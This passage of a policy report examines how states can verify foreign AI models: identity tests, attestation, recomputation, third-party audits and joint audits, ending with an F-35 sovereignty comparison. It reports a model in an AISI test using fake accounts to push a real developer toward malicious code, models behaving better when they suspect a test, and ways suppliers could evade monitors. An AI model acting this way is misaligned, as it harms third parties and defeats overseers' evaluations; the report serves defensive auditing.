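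The test measures the difference, *D*, between the outputs of two models, which is close to zero if the models are the same. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting compression or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It always detected when one model had been replaced with another, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four. Each audit cost less than a dollar. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models failed the test.

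The rank-based uniformity test needs a copy of the genuine model on the state's own machine. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send 100 ordinary prompts to the API, once each, and generate 100 local replies to every prompt. They score each reply by how predictable the local model finds its words, and rank the API's reply among the local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from that:

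*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th smallest rank, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over shares of substituted requests from 0 to 100 per cent. The average was 39 to 64 per cent for models compressed to 4 bits per weight, and 86 to 90 per cent for a hidden system prompt that disabled the model's safety rules. For 8-bit compression it was only 5 to 13 per cent, and false alarms alone would produce 5 per cent.

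Log-probability tracking is much cheaper. Before choosing a token (a word or part of one), a model assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these numbers. They do this ten times on each of two occasions, average the results for each candidate token within each occasion, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly split the twenty measurements into random halves and count how often the halves differ by at least as much.

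Checking a model every hour with log-probability tracking costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for model equality testing. On 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and model equality testing scored 0.670, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Log-probability tracking could detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single example, but changes made with LoRA adapters were harder for every method to detect. The main obstacle is that only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities.

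*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a test that needs only a model's text output. When asked for a random choice, language models favour some answers over others, and these preferences differ between models. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time. Bruckner asked 165 models for random or favourite numbers, colours, animals and so on in four languages, and compared the frequencies of their answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. With 240 one-word answers and the threshold set to make the false alarm and miss rates equal, both were 9.5 per cent.

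| Test | Reference | Other requirements | API queries per test | Cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Trusted copy, or the API's own earlier answers | None | About 250 | Under $1 | Median 77% for compression and watermarks |
| Rank-based uniformity test (Zhu and colleagues) | Trusted copy on a local machine | 10,000 local replies | 100 | 100 short replies, plus local computing | 39–64% for 4-bit compression, averaged over all shares |
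| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | The API's own earlier answers | Log-probabilities | 20, of one token each | $0.14 a year if hourly | Score of 0.915 on small changes |
| Single-token fingerprints (Bruckner) | Answers from a trusted deployment | Hidden reasoning switched off | 240, of one word each | A few cents at most | 9.5% misses at 9.5% false alarms |

The detection figures are not directly comparable, because each study used different alterations. The last test excludes some of the most capable models, because Bruckner left out those that always reason before answering. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, could not switch off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

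For a closed model, the state has no copy of its own to compare against. It can use the supplier's official API as the reference instead, which would expose a cheating reseller or local partner but not a cheating supplier, since the supplier controls both sides of the comparison. It can also save a set of answers on the day of its safety tests and compare later answers with those. This shows that something has changed, but not whether the cause was an update, new hardware or sabotage. Finally, it can use model equality testing to compare the answers that the auditors' account and the ministry's account receive at the same hour, which requires neither the weights nor anyone's permission. If the test finds a difference, the supplier is treating the two accounts differently.

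Such tests might also detect a backdoor that someone adds by fine-tuning after the audit, even if nobody uses the trigger. Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning on computer code by asking the model to continue Wikipedia articles, because fine-tuning tends to change a model's behaviour even on unrelated tasks. A careful attacker might avoid these side effects, and the tests would miss a backdoor that was there before the audit because the reference would contain it too.

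### Substituting only some requests

A supplier can make substitution harder to detect by doing it less often. Suppose it sends a random share *ε* of requests to a substitute model, and half of the substitute's replies are ones that the genuine model would practically never give. Each query then exposes the substitution with probability *ε*/2, so the chance that at least one of *m* queries exposes it is 1 − (1 − *ε*/2)^*m*. If the supplier diverts 10 per cent of requests, the state needs 32 queries for an 80 per cent chance of detection.

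Suppose instead that the models differ only in how often they give each answer. The genuine model answers "47" in 20 per cent of replies and the substitute does so in 40 per cent. If the substitute handles 10 per cent of queries, the overall rate rises from 20 to 22 per cent. The state needs about 3,200 queries to detect that rise, even if it knows the genuine model's rate exactly.

| Share of requests replaced | Chance that 80 queries expose it, if half the substitute's replies are unmistakable | Queries for 80% detection, same case | Queries for 80% detection, if only frequencies differ |
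|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Over 99.9% | 8 | 210 |
| 10% | 98% | 32 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 87% | 64 | 12,700 |
| 1% | 33% | 322 | 314,000 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 3,219 | 31 million |

Halving the share of answers that come from a substitute model doubles the number of queries needed to detect it in the easy case and quadruples it in the hard one. The easy case is realistic for unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues asked commercial models for random digits and typically needed about 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries to detect shares of 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent, though they measured success slightly differently. In a stricter version with 80 queries, they detected a 30 per cent share an average of 85 per cent of the time, with false alarms in 1.7 per cent of cases without substitution. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, many of them close relatives, that were too similar to tell apart reliably.

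These figures are reassuring about a supplier that wants to save money, because it has to use a different model for many requests to save much. A saboteur might do so for only one request in a thousand, and it can choose which one. If it targets only requests about air defence, the state will detect nothing by asking a million questions about random digits. Detection depends on the share of *test queries* that the different model answers, so the state should test with requests that resemble its sensitive work and send them from the accounts used for that work.

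### Recognising the monitor

The supplier could also recognise the test queries and answer them with the genuine model. Bruckner argues this would be hard because a tester can reword a request for a random colour in endless ways, but did not test any rewordings. Tian trained a simple classifier on several kinds of test questions, including requests for random numbers and questions about the model's identity. It recognised 98 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of real users' requests. A single "x" sent every hour would be even easier to spot. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts for this reason, but have not tried their test against a supplier that knows how it works.

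Tian studied a reseller that uses the genuine model for the first four turns of a conversation and a cheaper one afterwards. The switch saved 52 to 61 per cent of the bill in an eight-turn conversation, because the later turns carry most of the text. The cheaper model also picked up the style of the earlier turns, and the rate at which a classifier recognised Claude Haiku standing in for Claude Sonnet fell from 87 to 54 per cent.

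Long conversations also caused genuine models to fail verification. Tian compared models' answers late in a conversation with reference answers from new conversations, and model equality testing rejected each of the nine genuine models in at least 55 per cent of attempts.

Tian proposes sending the same conversation to the official model four times and ranking the reseller's reply among the four answers. After four turns, this detected 81 per cent of conversations with a substituted model and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of those without substitution, at a cost of about 45 cents for Sonnet. The test queries are ordinary turns of a real conversation, so the reseller cannot recognise them as tests. In a version with local models, the reseller replaced later turns at random. After eight turns, the test detected about 35 per cent of cases when the reseller replaced a quarter of those later turns,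 78 per cent when it replaced half, and all cases when it replaced every one. The method uses the official API as its reference, so it cannot test the supplier itself.

A cooperative supplier could make this check easier. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have an auditor prepare each model in advance so that the summaries of its reasoning use a secret set of words more often. The auditor can later look for those words in the summaries that users see. This authenticates the summary, but a supplier could still use another model to write the answer.

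### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software it has loaded. It could tell a state what is running on a machine that the supplier owns. It relies on chips that encrypt part of their memory, so that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter it. On a server with an Nvidia AI chip, it works roughly like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for it.
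2. When the server starts, its main processor computes a hash of the software it loads into protected memory. This hash is called a measurement.
3. The AI chip derives a second signing key from measurements of its own hardware and signs that key with the built-in one, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes.
4. The state's computer, the verifier, sends a random number. Both chips return signed reports that include it, which stops the supplier from reusing old reports.
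5. The verifier traces the signatures back to the chip makers' certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If everything matches, it sends its requests through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory.

The last step matters because a supplier could otherwise attest one machine and answer from another.

According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), the AI chip's report establishes the chip's identity, its firmware version and its ability to protect data, but not which model is running. To establish that, the measured software on the main processor has to hash the weights as it loads them and refuse any file with the wrong hash. The state would need to inspect that software and confirm that its measurement matches the source code. This is the binary equivalence problem again, but for a much smaller program than Huawei's. The state would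 also need the hash of the model its auditors tested, but not the weights themselves, so a supplier could accept this arrangement without giving away its most valuable property.

Checking slows the model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

The larger drawback is that the state must trust the chip makers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which an Intel processor and an Nvidia chip each produce a report. The state relies on both companies to have built the chips as they say and to have kept their signing keys safe. Both are American, so if the state worries that Washington could give an order to an American AI company, it has the same reason to worry about the chip makers. Attestation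 is more useful against a Chinese supplier or a local hosting partner, provided that they use such chips.

Attackers can also break the protection. In 2025, university researchers placed cheap devices between server processors and their memory, extracted signing keys and forged attestations. Chip makers generally reply that their designs do not cover attackers with physical access to the machine. But when a state uses a model through an API, the supplier is a potential attacker with that access. The measurement also describes the software only as it loads, so it does not rule out someone exploiting a flaw in that software later.

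Researchers have looked for ways to trust less hardware. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system in which a protected main processor checks an untrusted AI chip's results before using them. This removes the need to trust the maker of the AI chip, but not the maker of the processor.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

A state with a copy of the weights can check a foreign host's work by rerunning some requests on a second machine and comparing the answers. These often differ even when the host is honest. The rounding differences that stop a state from rebuilding a model exactly also affect its answers, and one changed word changes everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, set to always choose the most likely word, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs.

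One method checks the host's answer one token at a time. A model scores every candidate token, adds random noise to the scores, and outputs the token with the highest total. A starting number called the seed determines the noise. If the host discloses the seed, the verifier can run the host's answer through its own copy of the model and see which token that copy would have chosen at each position, given the words before it. More than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. Where they differ, the verifier records how much lower the host's token scored than its own choice, then averages these gaps over the answer.

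This method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens, about a page of text. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, and with one of the three models, a slight increase in randomness was hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between chips. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier can process the whole finished answer at once.

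Exact comparison is becoming possible in some settings. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer calculations whose results do not depend on what else the machine is processing. *Hawkeye* (2026) is about reproducing an AI chip's rounding on an ordinary processor.

Recomputation has a large advantage over test queries because the state can choose what to check after the host has answered, so the host cannot tell which requests it must treat honestly. If the host substitutes 1 per cent of answers, and each substitute is long enough to recognise, checking 300 random answers gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The state can also check every answer on a sensitive subject. Because the state repeats the calculation with the system prompt it believes is in use, recomputation should also reveal a hidden change to that prompt, which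 a hash of the weights would miss.

The difficulty is again access to the weights. A state that pays a company to host an open-weight model can already run this check, and needs no seed if it sends some requests with the randomness switched off. For a closed model, someone the supplier trusts with the weights would have to run the second machine. Cryptography could in theory remove that need by letting the supplier prove that it ran the right model without revealing the weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that the proof for one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days to produce, after about 23 days of preparation.

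## Third-party audits of foreign models

A supplier that would never give its model's weights to a foreign ministry may still let outside auditors examine them under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors can also see records that the state could not get by asking. The state may also be unable to hire people with the auditors' skills, because few people know how to search a large model's internal activity and AI companies compete for them. If forty governments rely on the same model, a single thorough audit could be useful to all of them, while forty separate tests through its API would largely repeat one another.

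The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the one team that could only query the model, which is all most outside auditors can do, failed. A single team's failure is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what Lamerton and Roger found about black-box audits of secret loyalties.

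### What each kind of access is good for

| What the auditor gets | Planted behaviour | Equal treatment | Continued access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Finds a trigger only by a lucky or well-informed guess | Enough for paired tests | No evidence |
| API without the supplier's filters | Filters can no longer hide a harmful reply | Separates the model's refusals from a filter's | No evidence |
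| Readings of internal activity | May reveal a motive that the reply conceals | Helps to explain a gap | No evidence |
| Weights, with permission to fine-tune | Allows scans and trigger inversion | Lets the auditor weaken a suspected cause and repeat the test | Useful only if the state keeps a copy |
| Training records and staff interviews | May uncover poisoned data or an order to plant something | May show whether a gap was intended | May show who can switch the model off, and how |

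Auditors need to test a model with its filters switched off because a developer can release the same model with different sets of filters. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, as Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An auditor who tested only Fable could easily conclude that the model had refused a request when a filter had blocked it.

Permission to fine-tune helps an auditor find abilities that a model has but does not show. If training on a few examples makes the model good at a task it had seemed unable to do, it probably had the ability already.

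Interviews need no new technology, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that their reliability depends on whether the people involved can lie undetected. Planting a backdoor may take very few people, so most of the staff could honestly say they know nothing about it.

The most an auditor can establish about continued access is how a shutdown would work, for example whether a copy of the model hosted by a local partner would stop running when its licence key expired.

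### What auditors do now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is the best-known government auditor. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and tests leading models before and after release. Companies give it early access voluntarily, so it could lose this access. The US government has reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, though it still tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November 2026.

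In July 2026, an AISI test of Claude Mythos 5 went badly wrong. The exercise was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A test through a filtered API might never have revealed this behaviour. But a state that tests unfiltered models in its own laboratory needs better containment than AISI had. AISI's decision to publish the incident counts in favour of its independence, because the incident embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic,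 whose cooperation it needed.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests foreign models, as this report's importing states would like to do. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, under a presidential plan described in CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that they also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

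A later CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model at the time. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, they scored 44 and 60. A wider gap on private questions can mean that a model was trained on the public ones. However, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini dropped about as much as V4 Pro, from 73 to 41, so PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply.

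In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, as Shen reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The institutes did not name the American models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

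An importing state can learn from these evaluations how capable a Chinese model is and how easily an attacker can misuse it. It learns almost nothing about backdoors or how the model treats Kenyans. The test for party narratives can reveal a slant towards Beijing's views but not towards Washington's. CAISI's parent department also has a commercial interest in the results. The Commerce Secretary used the 2025 results to call reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted", as Ticong reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). The measurements may well be right, but a state that takes no side between the US and China should rerun some of them, which it can do for DeepSeek and Kimi because their weights are open.

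METR, an American non-profit, gets more access to a company's internal information than most outsiders. In March 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or makers, after reading the unredacted version (METR, 2026). In May, METR judged that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey of model use whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse.

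METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, drew on internal company data and put the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up too. Readers therefore must take the estimate largely on METR's word. Even so, METR has shown that an outsider can see confidential material, disagree with the company and publish the disagreement.

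### Legal powers and voluntary promises

AISI and METR see what companies agree to show them, whereas the European Union can demand access. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the supplier complies with the Act, if the supplier's documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a supplier that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

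These powers cover only part of what an importing state wants to know. A planted backdoor in a widely used model could plausibly count as a systemic risk, but poorer service to Latvian speakers probably could not. Latvia also cannot order an evaluation on its own. The threat of a fine works best on companies that earn money in Europe, so a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away and sells nothing there has little to lose by refusing an evaluation.

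Elsewhere, states mostly have to rely on promises. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. A company that refuses an auditor can say that testing was not appropriate, so a state could hardly ever show that a signatory had broken its promise.

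### Grading the assurance

An audit can be anything from three weeks with an API to years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish these audits. Brundage heads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

| Level | Duration | Access | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
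| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | API to several versions, filters on or off, some internal documents | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Adds token probabilities, samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Adds the weights of all models and authority to examine anything | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Adds training data, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

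Brundage and colleagues say the last two dates depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 would be an improvement, but they are suited to finding mistakes and would probably miss deliberate deception. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A backdoor planted by the supplier is deliberate deception, so an importing state that fears one should take little comfort from a certificate at either level. Only AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose engine software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

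An honest audit can also mislead if it covers a different version of the model from the one the state uses. Companies keep many versions, including some adapted for one customer or installed in a customer's data centre, and the flagship may behave better than the rest. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, such as a particular system prompt, and to lapse when those conditions change. A ministry should ask for an audit of the version it will receive, then use identity tests to check whether it is still getting that version.

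### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass the audit and then misbehave once deployed. Evaluation awareness would do no harm if models behaved the same whether or not they suspected a test, a property that cheema calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

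AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96 per cent of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Good behaviour in that test is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks it is not being observed. The figure does not show that considering this changed the model's behaviour, or even that the model concluded it was being tested. Nor does it show that the model can tell tests from real work, because that depends on how often it considers the same possibility in ordinary use. If the rate there is also 96 per cent, the thought does not distinguish tests from real work.

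An auditor may need many more runs if a model can identify possible tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the runs it does not identify as possible tests, and never in the others. If it identified none, about 300 runs would give the auditor a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it identified 96 per cent of runs as possible tests, the auditor would need about 7,500 runs for the same chance.

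It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 included readings of the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of transcripts, these readings linked a suspicion of being tested to a choice the model made, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company does little to estimate whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been without the suspicion.

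*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment on whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. The experiment placed Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version barely changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and is described in the paper as very tentative, and the line may also have acted as a hint to behave well. But any state with API access can copy the design by running the same task with and without the announcement of a test.

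A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be mistaken. When AISI's researchers recreated the July incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is unreal. It seems right that an auditor should not excuse a failure because the model suspected a test, but should discount a pass for the same reason.

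More realistic tests are harder for a model to detect. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can give a test away. An importing state can build tests from a ministry's real files and requests, which foreign auditors lack. It can also let auditors grade a random sample of the answers the model gave in real use, when there was no test to detect, although a sample will still miss behavior that is rarely triggered.

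### Who chooses, pays and can silence the auditor

Outside auditors usually work under contracts that they negotiate case by case with the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can therefore influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. They propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

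Funding from the audited company is a concern, but it does not always compromise an audit. Huawei paid for the centre in Banbury, but the centre still published damning findings because British officials oversaw it and controlled publication. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 and took donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Those donors may want more scrutiny of their employers, but a state should still know about the donations before it adopts AVERI's standards.

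Control over publication probably matters more than payment. The supplier publishes some of AISI's and METR's findings in its own document about its model. METR's reviews also vary in how closely they check what the company leaves out. Its March 2026 review covered the redactions in the public version. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen some of the non-public evidence but did not review whether the company was right to exclude it. After its first review of this kind, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

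An importing state that commissions an audit should have the auditor report to it directly. The supplier can reasonably ask to remove trade secrets from the public version, but the auditor should be free to say how much was removed and whether it would change the conclusion.

A government auditor has a different conflict of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every US government body able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, which also buys from the companies and controls export licences for their chips. These bodies have good reason to check models for loyalty to China or to a company's management, but much less reason to check for loyalty to the executive itself. The foundation wants Congress to set up its own evaluator. That might protect Americans, but a foreign state would gain little if Congress and the president agreed about foreign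 intelligence.

A small state that relies on another country's AI institute cannot assume that it will be told about the flaws the institute finds. Britain's AISI, for example, works closely with the NCSC, the arm of GCHQ that assessed Huawei. If an institute with such ties found that a model leaks data from foreign ministries, its government could warn them, or it could keep quiet and read the data. There is no public evidence that AISI has ever been involved in this, and Britain has strong reasons to want flaws repaired in the models it uses itself. But friendly governments have exploited their customers' trust before. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss firm Crypto AG and read messages that other governments, including allies, encrypted on its machines.

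A failure demonstrated in a third-party audit is useful to an importing state whoever reports it, because the state can often reproduce it. An audit that finds no problems is less useful, because its value depends on whether the auditor looked for behaviour aimed at that state and would have disclosed it. Results on general capability carry over well between countries, but results on equal treatment do not, because an auditor in London, for example, is unlikely to have tested the model on Kenyan tax law in Swahili. Findings that go against the auditor's own interest deserve extra weight, so an American institute's criticism of an American model would be more convincing than its criticism of a Chinese rival.

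### Auditing together

Importing states could reduce these problems by commissioning audits jointly. A supplier can ignore Kenya alone more easily than Kenya, Vietnam, Chile and Portugal together. Each state could contribute test questions in its own language and pay a share of the cost, and all would receive the full results at the same time. They should agree in advance that any member may publish a serious flaw after the supplier has had time to repair it. Otherwise one member with something to gain from the flaw could stop the others from publishing it.

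Joint audits also let members use different methods. If three teams each have a 40 per cent chance of finding a given backdoor, and their methods are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is about 78 per cent. If all three run the same scanner, the chance stays near 40 per cent. The members should also compare the answers each gets in service, because the supplier might treat only one member badly.

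National institutes already cooperate to some extent. Besides the joint test of Kimi K3, AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and good evaluation practice with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperation in June. The institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science has published a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST. However, sharing methods is much easier than sharing access. A supplier that has let AISI examine a model before release has not necessarily agreed to let AISI pass the unpublished results to the Australian or German government.

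More partners also mean more chances for the weights to leak, which gives suppliers a good reason to refuse. Researchers have therefore proposed machines that reveal the results of an evaluation without revealing the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using the protected memory that also makes attestation possible. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Combining the two ideas, an evaluation could work like this:

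1. The supplier and the importing states choose the hardware together, inspect it, and guard it jointly.
2. The supplier loads its encrypted weights, and the machine records their hash.
3. The states load their test questions, also encrypted, so that the supplier cannot train a model to pass them.
4. Both sides approve the program that will run the tests.
5. The machine runs the tests and releases only the agreed results, signed together with the hash.
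6. The states use attestation to check that the model in service has the same hash.

Besides asking questions, the program in step 4 could scan the weights for backdoors and release only a list of suspected triggers, which would give the states a white-box test of a closed model. A cap on the size of the output would protect the supplier. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, so a one-megabyte cap would let out less than a millionth of the model.

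Nobody could rely on such a system yet. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, and Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe still need to be built or tested under attack. Step 4 also lets the supplier veto any new test. Auditors often find problems by following up an odd result, and a supplier with something to hide could approve the routine tests and veto the follow-up.

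## How arms buyers secure control and supply

A state cannot keep a foreign model available by examining it, however carefully. Arms buyers have dealt with this problem for much longer. A country that imports a fighter aircraft expects to fly it for decades and needs spare parts and software from the seller throughout. It therefore wants operational sovereignty, the ability to operate, maintain and modify an imported system without the seller's consent. Without that consent, buyers can usually operate the system and do part of the maintenance, but can modify little.

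### What Britain asked for and what it got

The F-35 is a stealth fighter made by America's Lockheed Martin. Britain joined the project in 1995 and paid $2 billion towards its development in 2001. In March 2006 the minister for defence procurement, Lord Drayson, told the US Congress that Britain had to be able to "integrate, upgrade, operate and sustain the aircraft as we see fit", without relying on others. According to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*, he said he could not sign the next agreement, on production and support, unless Britain got the technology it needed for that independence. Australia took the same position.

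In May, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would have operational sovereignty, though Warwick reported that officials were still working out the details. FlightGlobal reported that a committee of MPs then urged the Ministry of Defence to put most of its effort into an alternative aircraft if the assurances did not arrive by the end of the year. Drayson signed on 12 December, saying he had received the assurances. The Engineer's *Sovereignty assured* reported that by then the ministry was defining operational sovereignty as control over "essential aspects" of the aircraft. This is a looser standard than acting without recourse to others.

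Three years later the United States announced that no partner would get the F-35's source code. A programme official quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* confirmed that this included Britain. Instead, the United States would run a facility to develop the software and distribute upgrades. For *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime*, Moore, Ito and colleagues (2011) interviewed officials and company staff. James Arbuthnot, who chaired the Commons defence committee, told them that Britain needed the code to upgrade the aircraft without American approval, and would otherwise be at America's mercy. Some of the others were less worried and said Britain had received what it needed so far.

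The National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the result. Britain may use its F-35s whenever and wherever it chooses, which the Ministry of Defence calls freedom of action. An annex to the 2006 agreement sets out the requirements for this freedom. Britain planned five facilities to secure it in practice and has built four. To save money, Britain chose to postpone the fifth, which would check that the aircraft are still stealthy, to the 2030s.

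Britain has much less freedom to modify its F-35s. It wanted to fit Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, by December 2024, and now expects to have it in full service in the early 2030s. The American-led programme office gave the work a low priority and too few opportunities for testing. Britain does not control the order of upgrades, so Meteor could be delayed without anyone forbidding it. In the meantime, British F-35s carry an American missile.

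### Mission data and spare parts

Before a flight, ground crew load a mission data file onto an F-35, which helps the aircraft recognise enemy radars and show the pilot how to counter them. An F-35 with an old file can still fly, but it is easier to shoot down.

Britain writes its own F-35 files at a laboratory on an American air base in Florida. The laboratory is one of the four facilities that give Britain its freedom of action. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC* describes 40 British and 20 Australian military staff working there beside 30 Americans. Norway and Italy share a second laboratory, and a third, staffed by 40 Americans, serves the other foreign buyers. US policy bars these countries from running independent tests outside the continental United States and reserves certain tasks for American citizens.

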